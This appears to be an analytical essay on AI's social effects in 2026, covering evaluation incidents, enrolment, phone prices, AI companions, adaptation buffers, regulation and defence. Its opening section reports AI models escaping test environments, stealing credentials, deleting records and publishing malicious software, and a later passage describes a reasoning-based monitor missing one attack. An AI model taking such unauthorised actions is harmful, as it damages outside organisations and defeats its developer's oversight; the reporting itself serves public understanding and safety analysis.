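On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

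| Model | Harm | Limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company, and deleted records | The database it reached held several hundred rows |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The software was online for about an hour |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
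| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic's first assessment is that this was no worse than the other incidents |

Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. But the two organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. The public therefore learns of such cases mainly when developers search their own records, and these searches can miss cases, as Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

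Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that carried out a million such tests would expect about 43 break-ins. The rate is probably low because the models rarely had the opportunity to break in. In an Anthropic test that recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

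Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. In July Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model had chosen to stop. But when it restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, the model usually continued the attack.

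The models in these incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the public versions, which Anthropic thinks would have blocked the three attacks it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the agents that ordinary customers use, but they strongly support the claim that a model can harm outsiders before its developer has sold it to anyone. Deliberately connecting a model to the internet carries the same risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

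### The fall in computer science enrolment

Students choose a degree years before they know what the job market will look like. In autumn 2026, enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%.

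The decline had begun a year earlier. The economist Jacob Light found that enrolment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about two decades, as reported in The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Light regards the fall as a warning sign but not as proof that AI caused it.

In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, a survey from October 2025, 16% of students said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. That figure covers every subject and includes students who moved into computing as well as those who left it. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join. Gallup concluded that AI was not yet the main influence on students' decisions.

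The job market for programmers had weakened for other reasons too. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1% and attribute part of it to the very large number of students who enrolled during the boom. Job advertisements for software developers on Indeed peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed and around the time unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise. Computing enrolment had also dipped before, in the late 1980s and again after the dot-com crash, and later recovered (Independent on Saturday, *Fewer students choose computer science*).

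Part of the fall in graduate computing enrolment reflects a wider decline across US master's programmes, where enrolment fell by 3.7%. The same percentage fall in computing would account for a little over a third of its actual loss. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions limits on federal loans for graduate students, and the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* lists visa problems among the likely reasons for an earlier drop in computing master's students.

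The growth rate of undergraduate computing enrolment was 13 percentage points below that of undergraduate enrolment overall, so the decline in computing needs an explanation specific to the field. AI and the end of the hiring boom are both possible explanations, and their effects cannot be separated using the available figures. Separating them would be hard even with better data, because a student who reads that programmers cannot find work may blame AI whether or not it is responsible.

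The expectation has consequences even if it turns out to be wrong. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030. If students avoid computing now and employers still need as many programmers then, there will be a shortage. But the loss of skills may be smaller than the fall in computing enrolment. The National Student Clearinghouse found that students were moving to applied, data-focused and health-related programmes rather than abandoning science and technology altogether.

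### Dearer phones and computers

AI's effect on the price of electronics is easier to trace. Phones and computers need the same scarce memory chips as data centres. According to Android Authority's report on the shortage, the market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

The average price can rise 29% without every phone costing 29% more, because the average also rises when cheap phones leave the market. Suppose a shop sells five phones at $150 and five at $600, for an average of $375. If the manufacturer stops making two of the cheap ones, the average of the remaining eight is $431, which is 15% higher although no price has changed. This may account for part of the forecast rise, because IDC expects only about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.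 Some of the missing phones will no longer be on the market, and others will cost more than $200.

AI investment is clearly a major cause of this shortage, though IDC's figures are forecasts and do not include an estimate of what phones would have cost without that investment. Many people who never use AI will pay more for phones, and judging by the forecast, buyers of the cheapest phones will be hit hardest. This effect could also reverse sooner than most other social effects of AI. If the autumn's fall in AI shares led companies to cancel orders for data centres, more memory would be available for phones within a few production cycles, regardless of how capable AI models were by then.

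### Companions and school bans

Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are inside organisations, but a teenager who wants advice from a chatbot needs only a phone. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In a US survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, nearly half of children aged nine to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion (OPB, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows*, 2026).

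The young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this does not show that AI made them lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to try it. Suppose that 30 of 100 young people are already lonely, and that 15 of them try an AI companion, as do 18 of the other 70. About a third of the whole group then uses one, as in the survey. Among users, 45% are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, even though the companions have not changed how anyone feels.

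The survey could also hide a benefit, because lonely people might still be more common among users even if companions relieved some people's loneliness. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they started using companions, or randomly choose some of them to get access. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them a companion has not replaced every human friend. The figure does not measure whether they see those friends less.

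Schools have acted without waiting for such research. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that in September the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students.

The evidence on learning offers limited guidance. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently. A complete ban therefore stops some uses that may help along with others that probably do not. It also applies only at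 school. To address pupils having a chatbot write their essays at home, the school would have to change how it sets and marks work, which takes much longer than announcing a ban.

### Adaptation buffers

Schools can respond to a chatbot after pupils start using it, but a hospital needs its defences in place before criminals have a model that can attack its network. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

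Toner's argument starts from the observation that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Suppose a model that can help a beginner carry out a serious attack costs $100 million to train. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and the cost falls with it, an equally capable model would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and less than $500,000 after three.

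A government that tried to stop anyone from gaining such an ability would have to monitor more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to check anyone who owns a large piece of land. Controls can delay the spread of an ability, but Toner expects that trying to prevent it permanently would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

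Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of their best models for a while, and forecasters can lengthen it by identifying dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner. Toner suggests using the time to help operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, to build defensive software with the best available models, and to plan for recovery after a large attack. For biological threats, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures build what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls resilience, the capacity to adapt, rather than changing what AI systems can do.

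The buffer is probably short. Even the AI Security Institute's older estimate puts open-weight models only six to ten months behind the leading models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a lag of that length means the best open-weight models can handle tasks between a third and a seventh as long as the leading models can. Although that is a large difference in ability, six to ten months is little time for a hospital to replace its computers.

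Defenders don't get to use the whole buffer, either. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. The same delay in learning about a new ability would use up 45% of a six-month buffer, or 27% of a ten-month one. The buffer's length is also an average over many abilities. Toner warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer.

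No buffer covered the incidents inside OpenAI and Anthropic, because the harm did not require outsiders to have access to the models. The idea of a buffer applies to misuse, and Toner says explicitly that it helps much less against AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

### Legal timetables

Legislation takes longer than most estimates of the buffer. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law in July 2026.

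If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times in 18 months and becomes 32 times as long. If a model could do 16-hour tasks half the time when the law was signed, its successor could do 512-hour tasks, or nearly 13 working weeks, at the same success rate when the first audits began. But the horizon would grow only 14-fold at 4.7 months per doubling, the AI Security Institute's February estimate for hacking tasks, and sixfold at seven months, METR's older figure.

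If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between March and July 2027, as the older lag implies, they will do so at least six months before the first audit in Illinois. This timing is a more serious problem than the continued improvement of models. A 32-fold longer horizon would not make a model 32 times as dangerous, and an audit requirement remains useful as models improve because auditors can examine whatever the developer is doing that year. Auditing a large developer also does nothing about copies people have already downloaded.

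Reporting rules can take effect faster. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If OpenAI had faced such a deadline for the Medicare breach, counting from August 12, Australia could have heard about it nearly four weeks earlier. But most of the delay was the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, which the deadline would not have shortened.

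### Which harms slow adoption limits

Those who expect society to absorb AI slowly reply that if hospitals, courts and banks are slow to rely on AI, its mistakes can do little damage there, and institutions have time to learn from the first failures. The same models that help attackers also help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that AI creates risks of misuse but argues that extraordinary government intervention has enormous costs. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though inspectors had a scarce physical material to track.

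The argument about slow adoption holds well for harms that come from relying on AI. AI errors can lead a court to convict someone only if the court uses AI to assess evidence, and accounts staff lose their jobs to automation only if their firm automates the department.

Slow adoption of AI does not protect institutions from outside attacks. Services Australia did not have to adopt OpenAI's agent to suffer a breach, and neither did the companies that Claude entered. Slow adoption can make such attacks worse, because institutions that are slow to use AI are often slow to install security updates too. It also does not protect people from higher phone prices. AI companions have spread too quickly for slow adoption to delay their effects.

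The claim that defenders benefit from the same models is strongest for software, because a company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its customers. Some existing defences also worked in the 2026 incidents. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and the repository's security systems removed it automatically, though 15 systems had already run it. Many of the weaknesses that the Claude models exploited were ordinary, such as poor passwords. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome of such attacks. If that remains true, many organisations can substantially protect themselves without waiting for AI tools.

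How much they gain depends on how quickly they act. Suppose 1,000 organisations share a flaw that attackers will be able to exploit once an open-weight model catches up.

| Time for the number of vulnerable organisations to halve | Still vulnerable after 3 months | After 6 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 125 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 months | 500 | 250 | 99 |

With a six-month buffer, the slower group leaves 250 targets instead of 16. A better model for finding flaws would not change that number if the delay came from testing updates, replacing old equipment or getting a budget approved. Supporters of the slow-absorption view emphasise these same obstacles, so they cannot also assume that defenders will adopt AI quickly.

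AI monitors can repeat the mistakes of the models they watch. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on its incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably, but one that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

Biological defence depends less on software and more on things that take time to make. A model might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients, while an attacker does not need regulatory approval. The equipment and vaccine factories that exist when an ability becomes widely available matter more than the quality of the defenders' models, so work on them has to begin well before the buffer starts.
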